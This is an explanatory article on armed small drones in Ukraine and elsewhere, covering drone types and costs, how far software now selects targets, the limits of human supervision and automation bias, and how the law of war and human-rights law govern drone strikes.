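# Armed Small Drones: Autonomous Weapons Policy, Escalation and the Use of Lethal Force

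## What is the dispute about armed small drones?

Small armed drones are light, cheap, uncrewed aircraft that drop an explosive or explode on their target. Ten years ago insurgents in Iraq were experimenting with them. Today these drones account for most of the strikes along the front in Ukraine, and some can find or follow a target without a remote pilot. Governments, lawyers and soldiers disagree about how much of the decision to attack may be left to software, whether a state that destroys another state's drone makes a wider war more likely, and when a drone threat justifies killing the people behind it. The answers depend heavily on the type of drone and on whether an armed conflict already exists.

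### Types of drone

The simplest type is an unarmed camera drone, typically a four-rotor consumer model such as the Mavic from the Chinese firm DJI, which hovers over a position and sends back live video. Armies use it to find targets and correct artillery fire. The Washington think tank CNAS rated this work as more important than drone strikes in *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), its study of the first eighteen months of full-scale war in Ukraine. With a release device, the same drone can drop munitions, usually a grenade or two, and return for use in further attacks.

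The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the picture from the drone's camera. The drone is used only once, because the pilot crashes it into its target, which may be a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. The design comes from drone racing, and hitting a weak point on a moving tank takes a skilled pilot.

A loitering munition circles an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives and explodes. Long-range one-way attack drones are closer to slow cruise missiles. The best known, the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, flies at about 190 km/h. Russia builds thousands of them and uses them to attack Ukrainian cities and power stations.

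The American MQ-9 Reaper is at the large end of the range, with a wingspan of 20 metres. Air Force Special Operations Command (2015) lists a remote crew of a pilot and a sensor operator, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper* lists an armament of up to eight Hellfire missiles. The Reaper is relevant here because states were shooting down large drones before small ones became common, and part of the argument over shoot-downs concerns aircraft of its size.

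| Type | Typical cost | Typical range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | up to about $2,500 | up to about 30 km |
| Munition-dropping drone | slightly more than the camera drone it starts from | less than the same drone unloaded |
| FPV drone | about $500 | about 20 km, much more for some new models |
| Loitering munition | $30,000 to $90,000 | tens of kilometres |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | $35,000 to $50,000 | 1,000 to 3,000 km |
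| Reaper | $30 million to $50 million | 1,850 km, with 27 hours in the air |

Some of these figures are less certain than others. The prices for loitering munitions are estimates by the market-research firm Straits Research and range from Poland's Warmate at the low end to the American Switchblade 600 at the high end. The 3,000 km is President Zelenskyy's figure for Ukraine's upgraded FP-1, which Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s $50,000 drone just did what only $500,000 munitions could* prices at as little as $50,000. The Reaper's price is a US Air Force figure reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which put the potential cost of recent Reaper losses, most of them around the war with Iran, at over $1.3 billion.

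Range figures for small drones quickly go out of date. TechRadar's *Cheaper than an iPhone* describes a $500 FPV drone with software guidance that reportedly struck Russian supply lines 110 km away. Drone categories also increasingly overlap. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes an intermediate class of one-way drones that fly 30 to 200 km, cost thousands of dollars and use AI guidance to home in on targets despite jamming. Even short-range drones can hit targets deep inside enemy territory if they are launched nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine released dozens of small drones from trucks close to Russian airbases and set large aircraft on fire.

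Hitting a target with drones can cost much more than the price of one drone. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Shahed-type attacks cost Russia roughly $350,000 for each target struck. At $35,000 a drone, that would mean about ten launches for every hit. Russia's most cost-effective missile is still more expensive, at around $1 million per target.

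### The steps of an attack

In any drone attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, select it as the target, and strike it. In a common case in Ukraine, a camera drone over a road shows a moving shape. A soldier watching the video recognises an enemy supply truck and rules out a farmer's lorry. A commander decides that the truck is worth a drone. A pilot flies an FPV drone into it, while the camera drone stays to film the result. In *Countering the Swarm*, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) describe a similar chain for defenders, who must detect, locate, track and identify the incoming drone, choose a weapon, attack, and check whether they need to attack again, usually within minutes.

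Autonomy means handing some of these steps to software. With terminal guidance, people still find, identify and select the truck, and software only steers the last stretch, so the drone can hit even if jamming cuts the pilot's link. When a drone searches an area, recognises trucks and dives on one of them, software also selects the target. Sari (2026) observes that most definitions of an autonomous weapon require it to select and engage targets without human intervention. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for American legislators, explains a looser vocabulary in which a human "in the loop" picks the target, one "on the loop" can watch and halt the weapon, and one "out of the loop" does neither.

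Weapons that take over the whole chain have existed for decades. Sari's example is the Phalanx, a gun that has defended warships since 1980 and that searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires by itself. It usually targets missiles closing fast on a ship at sea, which few other objects resemble. Machine learning now lets software recognise many more kinds of object against a changing background, and Sari expects autonomous targeting to spread to more targets and more places. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which states have entrusted with promoting the law of war, warns of a similar trend in policy towards looser limits on where militaries may use such weapons and against which targets.

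### Four bodies of law

The UN Charter governs whether a state may use force against another state. Article 2(4) prohibits it, and ICRC's *Jus ad bellum and jus in bello* lists two exceptions, self-defence and action that follows a decision of the UN Security Council. Article 51 recognises the right of self-defence when an "armed attack" occurs, which lawyers generally take to mean a grave use of force, more serious than a border skirmish.

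The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the conflict. An invader's drone that destroys a tank may therefore comply with the law of war even though the invasion violates the UN Charter. Deliberately hitting a hospital full of patients with a drone is unlawful even for a defender who has the right to fight. The ICRC gives a practical reason for applying the same rules to both sides. Otherwise, each would claim to be the victim of aggression, and the rules that protect the wounded and civilians would not be applied while they argued.

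Outside armed conflict, human-rights law sets the limits on force. Diakonia's *Understanding international humanitarian law* classes protests, riots and other isolated acts of violence as situations outside armed conflict. Police may use force, but they may kill intentionally only when that is unavoidable to protect life.

National law determines who may fly, jam, seize or shoot down a drone inside a country. It can restrict soldiers far more at home than abroad. Pettyjohn and Campbell limited their study of American drone defence to overseas operations because, in the United States, many agencies share the work and various legal authorities restrict how anyone may engage a drone.

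### When does a situation count as an armed conflict?

A soldier may normally kill an enemy drone pilot in wartime, but a police officer may not kill one in peacetime when an arrest would be enough. Whether a killing is lawful can therefore depend on whether there is an armed conflict. The Geneva Conventions, the main treaties of the law of war, do not define that term. Their drafters omitted a definition on purpose because governments had been able to avoid the rules by denying that they were at "war", and the drafters wanted a test based on facts.

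The threshold for an armed conflict between states is very low. According to the ICRC's *How Is the Term “Armed Conflict” Defined in International Humanitarian Law?* (2024), any resort to armed force by one state against another is enough. The fighting need not last, the other side need not shoot back, and even a minor skirmish may qualify. Force on another state's territory without its consent also counts, even if the attacker says it was targeting only an armed group there. But the force has to be hostile, so a mistake does not start an armed conflict, nor does an individual who acts beyond his authority.

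Under the ICRC's test, a military drone that crosses a border and explodes in an empty field starts an armed conflict if the neighbouring state sent it deliberately, even if it hurts nobody, but not if a navigation fault carried it there. The crater looks the same either way, and the country where it landed may have no evidence of what the sender intended. Even if an armed conflict has begun, whether that country can respond with force depends on the UN Charter, and the explosion may be too minor to count as an armed attack.

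The threshold is much higher for fighting that involves an armed group. The group must be organised, and the violence must be intense. Signs of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters, control of territory and the ability to plan operations. Signs of intensity include the number and length of clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and the number of civilians who flee. No single sign is essential, and the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that one use of force could be intense enough. When an American used a consumer drone to drop home-made bombs on his former girlfriend's house in 2019, it was a matter for the police and the criminal courts. But the Islamic State was a party to an armed conflict when it dropped grenades from similar drones while holding the Iraqi city of Mosul against an army.

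Drones that a state supplies to an armed group complicate this. Selling or giving weapons does not by itself make a state a party to the conflict. But if the state also helps plan the group's military activity, and so has what courts call "overall control" of the group, the group's attack on another state counts as a conflict between the two states. This distinction matters in practice because Iran has supplied drones to militias across the Middle East for two decades, but applying it depends on facts that both Iran and the militias have reason to hide.

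No central authority decides whether a situation is an armed conflict. The parties classify it themselves, and the ICRC makes its own assessment for its own work. At least at the start, a government therefore makes its own classification, even if it wants wider powers to kill or does not want to admit to a war.

### From Mosul to Ukraine

The Islamic State was the first armed group to make small drones a regular weapon. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, dates its first drone killing to October 2016, when a bomb hidden inside a drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it. In January 2017 the group published a video of its modified quadcopters dropping munitions fairly accurately. By that spring, during the battle for Mosul, it was carrying out 60 to more than 100 such attacks a month across Iraq and Syria. The head of US special operations forces recalled a day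 when 70 drones were in the air, twelve of them overhead at once, and could be countered only with rifles and machine guns.

The campaign faded as the group lost territory, and observers reported only seven drone sightings in September 2017. Rassler does not attribute many deaths to it. The campaign was important because it showed that buyers working through at least 16 companies in seven countries could assemble a small drone fleet from commercial goods, and that the group could fly it below airspace that American jets controlled.

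States then advanced the use of drones in war. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) lists Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh, the territory over which Armenia and Azerbaijan fought in 2020, among the battlefields that drones transformed before Ukraine. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* reports that Russia and Ukraine had both spent years testing small military drones by the time Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukraine then pioneered attacks with first-person-view (FPV) drones as a cheap substitute for weapons it lacked, and by the summer of 2023 Russia was using FPV drones against Ukraine's counteroffensive.

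CNAS judged early in 2024 that artillery still dominated the fighting and that people still piloted most of the drones. The judgement on artillery is now out of date. The KSE Institute (2025), a research centre in Kyiv, reported that drones engaged 80 to 85 per cent of frontline targets in 2025 and that Ukraine could build 10 million a year. In June 2026 the Ukrainian government counted more than 800,000 targets hit by drones since January and attributed over 90 per cent of Russian losses to drones, as RBC-Ukraine reported in *Українські дрони від початку року уразили 800 тисяч ворожих цілей* (2026). By September the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent, as Thomas (2026) reported in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. These figures come from one side and variously measure targets, losses and strikes, but they all indicate,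 by a wide margin, that drones now dominate the fighting.

The method has since spread. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran* reports that the United States opened its 2026 campaign against Iran with, among other weapons, a one-way attack drone it had copied from Iran's Shahed.

### The three disputes

One dispute is about whether weapons should be allowed to choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations that want to ban weapons that do. They doubt that software can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, and they ask who would be held responsible for its errors. The ICRC wants a treaty that combines prohibitions with restrictions. The United States does not support a ban, and argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can make strikes on military objectives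 more accurate and less harmful to civilians. Evidence about how well the machines work could in principle narrow this disagreement, but some opponents would object to a machine selecting a person to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

Another dispute is over whether destroying drones spreads conflict. Shooting down a drone doesn't kill a pilot or lead to a crew's capture, so its owner has less to avenge. But this also tempts governments to send drones where they would not risk a pilot. CNAS found that both armies in Ukraine were willing to fly drones on missions with little chance of success. If each incident is safer but there are many more incidents, the total risk could rise or fall. European governments have had to weigh this since Russian drones entered the airspace of Poland and Romania, both NATO members. NATO strengthened its air defences in response.

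The remaining dispute is about killing the people who operate the drones. On 17 October 2023 Iranian-backed militias launched two one-way drones at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. American troops shot down one, but the other, though damaged, got through and injured several of them. Shooting at a drone endangers few people apart from those beneath it, but stopping the next one may mean killing the crew at the launch site. In Ukraine both armies routinely hunt drone pilots, which raises little legal difficulty because the pilots are enemy soldiers in an acknowledged war. In a country at peace, a guard who sees a man with a controller beside an airbase has a much narrower right to shoot him, and a few seconds to decide whether the man is an attacker or a hobbyist.

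## How far do armed drones now choose their own targets?

As of December 2026, a person still chooses the target in most armed drone attacks in Ukraine. Software routinely steers the drones over the last stretch to their targets, and it often helps crews recognise what the camera shows. Some drones have probably killed people after selecting a target themselves, but nearly all the public evidence for this comes from Ukrainian officials and manufacturers.

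The growth of drone warfare is a poor measure of autonomy. Thomas reported Fedorov's figure that drones carry out about 95 per cent of battlefield strikes, but this figure does not separate drones flown by pilots from drones that find their own targets. Most strikes still need a lot of human labour. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that one FPV strike typically takes three to six people, including a pilot for each drone, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

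### Why jamming pushes both sides towards autonomy

A piloted drone relies on signals from navigation satellites to work out its position, and on a radio link to send video to its pilot and receive commands. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Hills, buildings and the curve of the earth can also block the pilot's link, often as the drone descends towards its target. CSIS observes that most of today's drones crash or drift off course without that link.

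Onboard software reduces a drone's need for signals. A drone that can work out its own position does not need satellite navigation, and one that can follow a truck by itself does not need a pilot for the final dive. If it can also find the truck, it does not need a link to a pilot at all.

Both armies also get around jamming by flying FPV drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable to carry video and commands without a radio link. The pilot keeps full control, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

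The need to save labour and to strike at long distances encourages autonomy, as jamming does. Each function that software performs frees part of a crew. Far behind the front, a drone without a link to its operator can normally attack only fixed objects whose coordinates the operator already knows. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, argues that Russia wants autonomous search mainly because it would let long-range drones hunt moving targets without a satellite network like Starlink.

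### What each function decides

| Function | What software takes over | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellites | working out where the drone is | the target |
| Terminal guidance | steering the last stretch | the target |
| Target recognition | marking and labelling possible targets | whether to attack one of them |
| Search and selection | finding a target and attacking it | the area, the types of target and the time of launch |

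Navigation without satellites is the oldest of these functions. In the 1980s, American Tomahawk cruise missiles already checked their position by comparing pictures of the ground with stored images. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, a cheap computer the size of a bank card can now do the same, and Russia has put such systems into several types of drone. A drone with only this function flies to a place that somebody chose before launch.

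Terminal guidance is the best-documented use of machine vision in combat. The pilot marks an object on the screen, and the software follows it even if it moves. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes this as the only use of machine vision that had become common until now. If the link fails after the pilot has marked the target, nobody can call off the attack when a civilian steps into view.

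CSIS describes automatic target recognition as routine in Ukraine. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) likewise finds that both sides have deployed drones that use AI to recognise targets and guide themselves. The software picks out a vehicle in the video, labels it and waits for a person to confirm the attack.

The step from there to selecting targets is technically small, because a programmer only has to remove the request for confirmation. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN conclude that the necessary hardware and software already exist. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), by contrast, reports that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both can be right, since a drone may be able to attack without an operator but choose its targets much less well than the operator would. Such a small change also makes autonomy hard to verify,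 because two drones that look identical may differ only in a setting.

### Evidence that drones have selected targets

The first widely reported case comes from Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on the country reported that, a year earlier, forces allied with the Tripoli government had used drones and loitering munitions to pursue commander Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor loitering munition from the Turkish firm STM, and wrote that users had programmed such weapons to attack without a data link to an operator. Newspapers soon called this the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

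The panel did not identify an attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its own target, or say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. STM's chief executive later said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. The case shows that a drone advertised with autonomous functions had reached a battlefield, but not that anyone used those functions to select a target.

New Scientist magazine published a more specific claim on 10 June 2026. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test, held two years earlier, of drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a "Terminator mode", and that crews who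 later flew piloted drones over the area concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and one truck.

The claim relies on statements by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker who spoke to the magazine at an event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In August 2026, *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, called his statements the only evidence that such a system had killed soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) also treats the test as unconfirmed. If the test happened as Kokhanovskyy described, the software did little to distinguish between targets. He said the drones would kill everything they saw, so protecting anyone who was not a Russian soldier depended on the people who chose the area.

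Analysts cite Russia's V2U as autonomous more often than any other drone. In a 2025 analysis, Ukraine's military intelligence service said that the V2U uses AI to search for and select targets on its own. CSIS describes the drone inconsistently. It states that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy and that the V2U comes closest, but it also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" and later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Part of the difference may come from CSIS's standard for complete autonomy, which requires a drone to receive only a goal, plan its own route, find its target and decide how to strike it. A drone could fall well short of that standard and still select what it attacks. The public record lacks a set of V2U attacks in which investigators have shown that the software, and no person, selected the targets.

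The strike with the most detailed evidence took place in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone of a type called Molniya killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station. Meduza lists the reasons why Ukrainian investigators think no operator was guiding it:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted a radio signal.
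- Investigators found small commercial computers from the American firm Nvidia inside drones of this type.
- The computer held unencrypted images of the terrain, as well as code that, according to the investigators, showed which kinds of target the software had learned to recognise and attack.

The missing antennas and radio silence are weaker evidence than the code that the drones chose their own targets. A drone flying to stored coordinates doesn't need a radio link either, whereas software that recognises particular objects and attacks them would amount to target selection. Outsiders depend on Ukraine's account of that code. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* that Russia has not publicly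 acknowledged the incident.

The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a place, such as a petrol station, and that the software then picks an object there, such as a propane tank. In this case the drone hit a wall before it reached the tanks. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), like much of the press, called the drone fully autonomous. But even if the investigators are right, a person made the larger decision, because sending an explosive drone to a petrol station put the people there in danger before the software selected anything.

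### The attack on Kyiv

Jamming may leave a drone to rely on its own guidance in the middle of an attack. On 2 December 2026 Russia sent 29 jet-powered drones against Kyiv and its suburbs in daylight, killing nine people and damaging four apartment buildings, the National Opera House and the German embassy, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). The air force had already reported 77 drones across the country overnight, 52 of them jet-powered, according to Rannou's *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

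Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises President Zelenskyy on defence technology, blamed the pattern of damage on autonomous guidance. He said one jamming system over Kyiv blocks satellite navigation and another disrupts radio control, so the drones fell back on their own guidance and struck the city practically at random. His account also appears in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

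Random strikes are weak evidence that software selected the targets. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, quotes Beskrestnov on two ways a jammed drone may behave. Under the standard program it keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, and under another it strikes anywhere. According to The New Voice of Ukraine, he thinks the drones on 2 December did not follow the standard program. If he is right, they were autonomous in that nobody was steering them, but some may not have chosen a target in any useful sense. His argument also relies on where the drones hit, and Russia may have intended some of those hits.

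The attack illustrates that jamming can save the power station or barracks a drone was meant to hit, but the drone still carries its explosive over a city. Ukraine makes its own jammers but, as Beskrestnov pointed out, it imports the effective missiles for destroying these drones, so it cannot always shoot down the drones it has jammed.

Some analysts see the daytime raids as experiments. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports the analyst Ivan Luzghin's view that Russia is using Kyiv to calibrate AI guidance and studying civilian footage to see what its drones hit. He counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones launched at the city in daylight over 48 hours. After another drone killed at least four people at a Kyiv shopping centre on 3 December, Zelenskyy said instead that Russia was trying to break normal life in Ukrainian cities. The timing fits both explanations, because cameras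 work better in daylight and more people are in the streets.

Ukraine is also testing drones that select targets. Meduza cites Fedorov's statement that the tests are taking place in Russian-occupied Crimea, with no reported deaths so far. Yet UNITED24 Media reports that defence ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. The rules therefore seem to allow some experiments, or else the armed forces are conducting them before the rules permit them.

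### Hit rates and mistaken targets

The available figures on accuracy mostly concern drones whose target a person has chosen. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the part of the front and the pilot's skill. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that on-board guidance raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not results from a controlled comparison, and crews may save the better drones for easier targets or give them to better pilots. Still, the improvement is large enough to explain why both armies want on-board guidance.

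A hit rate counts every strike on the selected target, even if the drone has mistaken an ambulance for a military vehicle. For drones that select their own targets, how often they mistake something else for a target matters more, and neither army has published that rate. UNITED24 Media's figure of up to 95 per cent for AI-assisted drones applies to interceptors, which attack other drones in the air. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN mention an error rate of 25 per cent only as a hypothetical, to argue that an army with enough cheap drones could tolerate it.

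In that argument, an error only wastes a drone. In a town, an error may also kill a civilian, and even accurate software can make many such errors where targets are rare. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles use a road and 50 of them are military. Software that recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones would flag about 48 of each, so half of the vehicles it attacked would be civilian. On a front line where every vehicle is military, the same software would make no such mistakes. An accuracy figure for a drone is therefore of little use without a description of where the army intends to use it.

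### What has been a swarm, and what has not

In a swarm, drones share information and adjust to one another. They can divide up a search area, avoid attacking the same truck twice, take over the task of a drone that crashes, and find targets for one another. Launching many drones at once increases the number that get through, but it does not make them a swarm. CSIS estimates that Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukrainian cities in October 2025, nearly 24 for every missile. Most of that campaign needed only a flight plan for each drone.

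By this standard, the six drones in Zaporizhzhia were probably not a swarm. If none of them transmitted a radio signal, they could hardly have exchanged information unless they watched each other through their cameras.

Drones that coordinate with one another have been used in combat only on a small scale. *Israel used world's first AI-guided combat drone swarm in Gaza attacks* (Hambling, 2021), in New Scientist, reported that Israeli troops had used coordinated drones in May 2021 to locate and help strike militants. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations. In a typical mission, one drone scouted the route and two others coordinated between themselves when each would drop its bombs. The units had used up to eight drones together, and the company had tested 25. People still chose the target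 and authorised the attack, so a swarm can coordinate itself without selecting its own targets.

Demonstrations have involved far larger numbers. In October 2016 American fighter jets released 103 tiny Perdix drones over a test range in California, which flew in formation and made some decisions collectively. The drones were unarmed, and nobody was jamming them or shooting at them. Vulnerability to jamming is a reason to make drones autonomous, but a swarm that exchanges information by radio is still vulnerable, because a jammer can break the links between the drones as well as the link to the pilot.

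The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group now leads the main American effort. It replaced Replicator, a 2023 programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. The group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and CSIS reports that the Pentagon has requested roughly $54 billion for it for the 2027 financial year. In January 2026 the Pentagon offered up to $100 million in prizes for software that would let a commander direct groups of drones in ordinary language. A separate initiative, Drone Dominance, focuses on buying large numbers of small attack drones. The Pentagon is also creating an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, 2026) gives 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin work.

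CSIS considers it easier to buy drones than to make them work together. American manufacturers each supply control software for their own products, so drones from different firms do not readily work together. In May 2026 the US Army held an event at Fort Carson in Colorado where companies tried to connect their systems. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone and manages them through Delta, a shared digital map that volunteers began in 2016 and that now combines live video, sensor reports and the positions of friendly drones. Delta helps people coordinate drones but is not itself a swarm. CSIS expects that this kind of coordinating software will eventually assign targets too, and the decision to attack would then no longer be made inside any single drone. The fear that swarms could kill people on a mass scale is part of the debate over a treaty.

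### How many drones can one person supervise?

Armies often respond to worries about autonomy by promising that a person will approve each attack, but this quickly becomes difficult as one person supervises more drones. If one person supervises N drones, and each needs a decision every T seconds, the supervisor has T/N seconds for each decision. With 20 drones that each need a decision every 60 seconds, the supervisor has 3 seconds. At that rate, a supervisor who needs 15 seconds to look at a picture properly can handle only four drones.

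In practice it is even harder, because the requests would not arrive evenly. Suppose they arrive at random, on average one every 3 seconds. If each check takes 2 seconds, a request waits about 2 seconds on average before the supervisor reaches it. If each check takes 2.7 seconds, the average wait rises to about 12 seconds. In that time a drone at 100 km/h flies more than 300 metres, and a truck may leave the road or a bus may arrive.

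The calculation leaves out several ways to reduce supervisors' workload. An army can add supervisors, and drones that are still searching may need no decision for many minutes. A supervisor can also approve a group of targets at once. One careful decision may be as good as twenty when twenty tanks are advancing across an empty field, but a single approval for twenty vehicles on a public road means that nobody has looked at most of them. Group approval is safe only if the targets are alike and the situation is unlikely to change before the drones strike.

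The calculation also assumes that the drones can communicate with their supervisor. Armies most want autonomy where jamming has cut that link, and there the supervisor cannot intervene. People can then exercise control only before launch, by choosing the area, target type and time limit.

A supervisor who has time may still trust automated advice too readily, even against other evidence. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it with a simulated flight task in which some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others had none. The group without the aid did better at monitoring. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice even when it contradicted their training and instruments they knew to be accurate.

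Targeting software invites the same errors. In a 2025 study summarised by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, point out that the operator may take the final decision, but the system has already chosen which targets to show. The faster it produces recommendations, the less time the operator has to check each one, and in the extreme case the operator merely presses the button. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, went further, telling UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine. That is too strong as a general claim. It applies much better to a supervisor with 3 seconds than to a commander who can stop a bad attack because they have several minutes, a clear picture and the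 authority to refuse.

More time alone does not solve the problem. In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence crew near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. The crew had only one target and about a minute to assess it. The British inquiry found that Patriot crews trained to react quickly and to trust the system, and that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited.

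*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) suggests that a short course in the software could leave an operator more confident in it but no better at spotting its mistakes. In the study, 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, people with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public under no threat, so the result may not carry over to soldiers in combat. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, found that a button for cancelling an attack is not enough for effective control, which also depends on the operator's training, the design of the screen, the difficulty of the task and the time available.

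## When is it lawful to attack with an explosive drone?

No treaty bans explosive drones as such, whether a pilot or software steers them. In an armed conflict, soldiers may use them against enemy fighters and military equipment, under the same rules that govern rifles and artillery. Outside armed conflict, the much stricter human-rights limits on police use of force apply, and an explosion that endangers everyone nearby rarely complies with them.

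### The rules in war

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to review a new weapon before they use it. Government lawyers must decide whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A weapon fails the review if, for example, nobody can aim it at a specific military target. An FPV drone with an ordinary explosive charge passes easily, because its pilot can steer it into a single vehicle. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the protocol. The United States does not, but its defence department reviews new weapons as a matter of policy.

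This procedure suits missiles, which take years to develop, better than small drones. Workshops near the front in Ukraine fit new munitions to commercial drones within days. Article 36 also covers weapons that a state buys or adapts, but states do not have to publish their reviews, so outsiders rarely know whether one took place. Soldiers can also use an approved weapon unlawfully, so most of the law concerns the individual attack.

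The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A farmer's lorry qualifies while it is carrying shells to the front. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker who is unsure whether someone is a civilian must treat them as one. A drone pilot who sees an unarmed cyclist out of uniform near the front may not attack on the chance that the cyclist is a soldier.

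The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. Courts look at what a reasonable commander would have expected with the information available at the time, so heavy civilian harm does not by itself prove a crime.

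Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a moment that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the equipment. The crew of a camera drone that can hover for half an hour has time to check whether a man is armed, so the law requires more of them than of gunners firing at a map reference. An FPV pilot has less time, and the drone normally cannot return, but the pilot can still steer it into an empty field, and sparing a civilian justifies losing a $500 drone. If software selects the target, people have to satisfy all these rules before launch.

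Drones can also scatter mines. Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) treats mines dropped from aircraft as "remotely delivered". At least 90 per cent of such anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. An army must record where it drops them and, if circumstances permit, warn civilians. Russia, Ukraine and the United States have accepted these limits. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits all anti-personnel mines, but Russia and the United States never joined it. Ukraine joined, then announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no clause allowing suspension.

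Amended Protocol II also restricts booby-traps, which explode when someone disturbs an apparently harmless object. It bans attaching them to wounded or dead people, toys, food or medical supplies, and it bans harmless-looking portable objects built specially to contain explosives. In 2016, an Islamic State drone worked like a booby-trap, killing two Kurdish soldiers while they examined it. It is arguable whether the ban on portable objects covers a real drone with a bomb hidden inside, since the drone has another use and soldiers have good reason to suspect any enemy drone. Hiding a bomb in a toy drone would be a much clearer violation.

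### Surrendering to a drone

Nobody may attack a soldier who clearly surrenders, or one too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does not fight on or try to escape. Soldiers have surrendered to drones for decades. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an American reconnaissance drone. Ukraine published instructions for surrendering to its drones in 2022. In May 2023, a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signalled to a Ukrainian drone that he was surrendering. The crew dropped him a note telling him to follow the drone, and it led him to Ukrainian lines while his own side fired at him.

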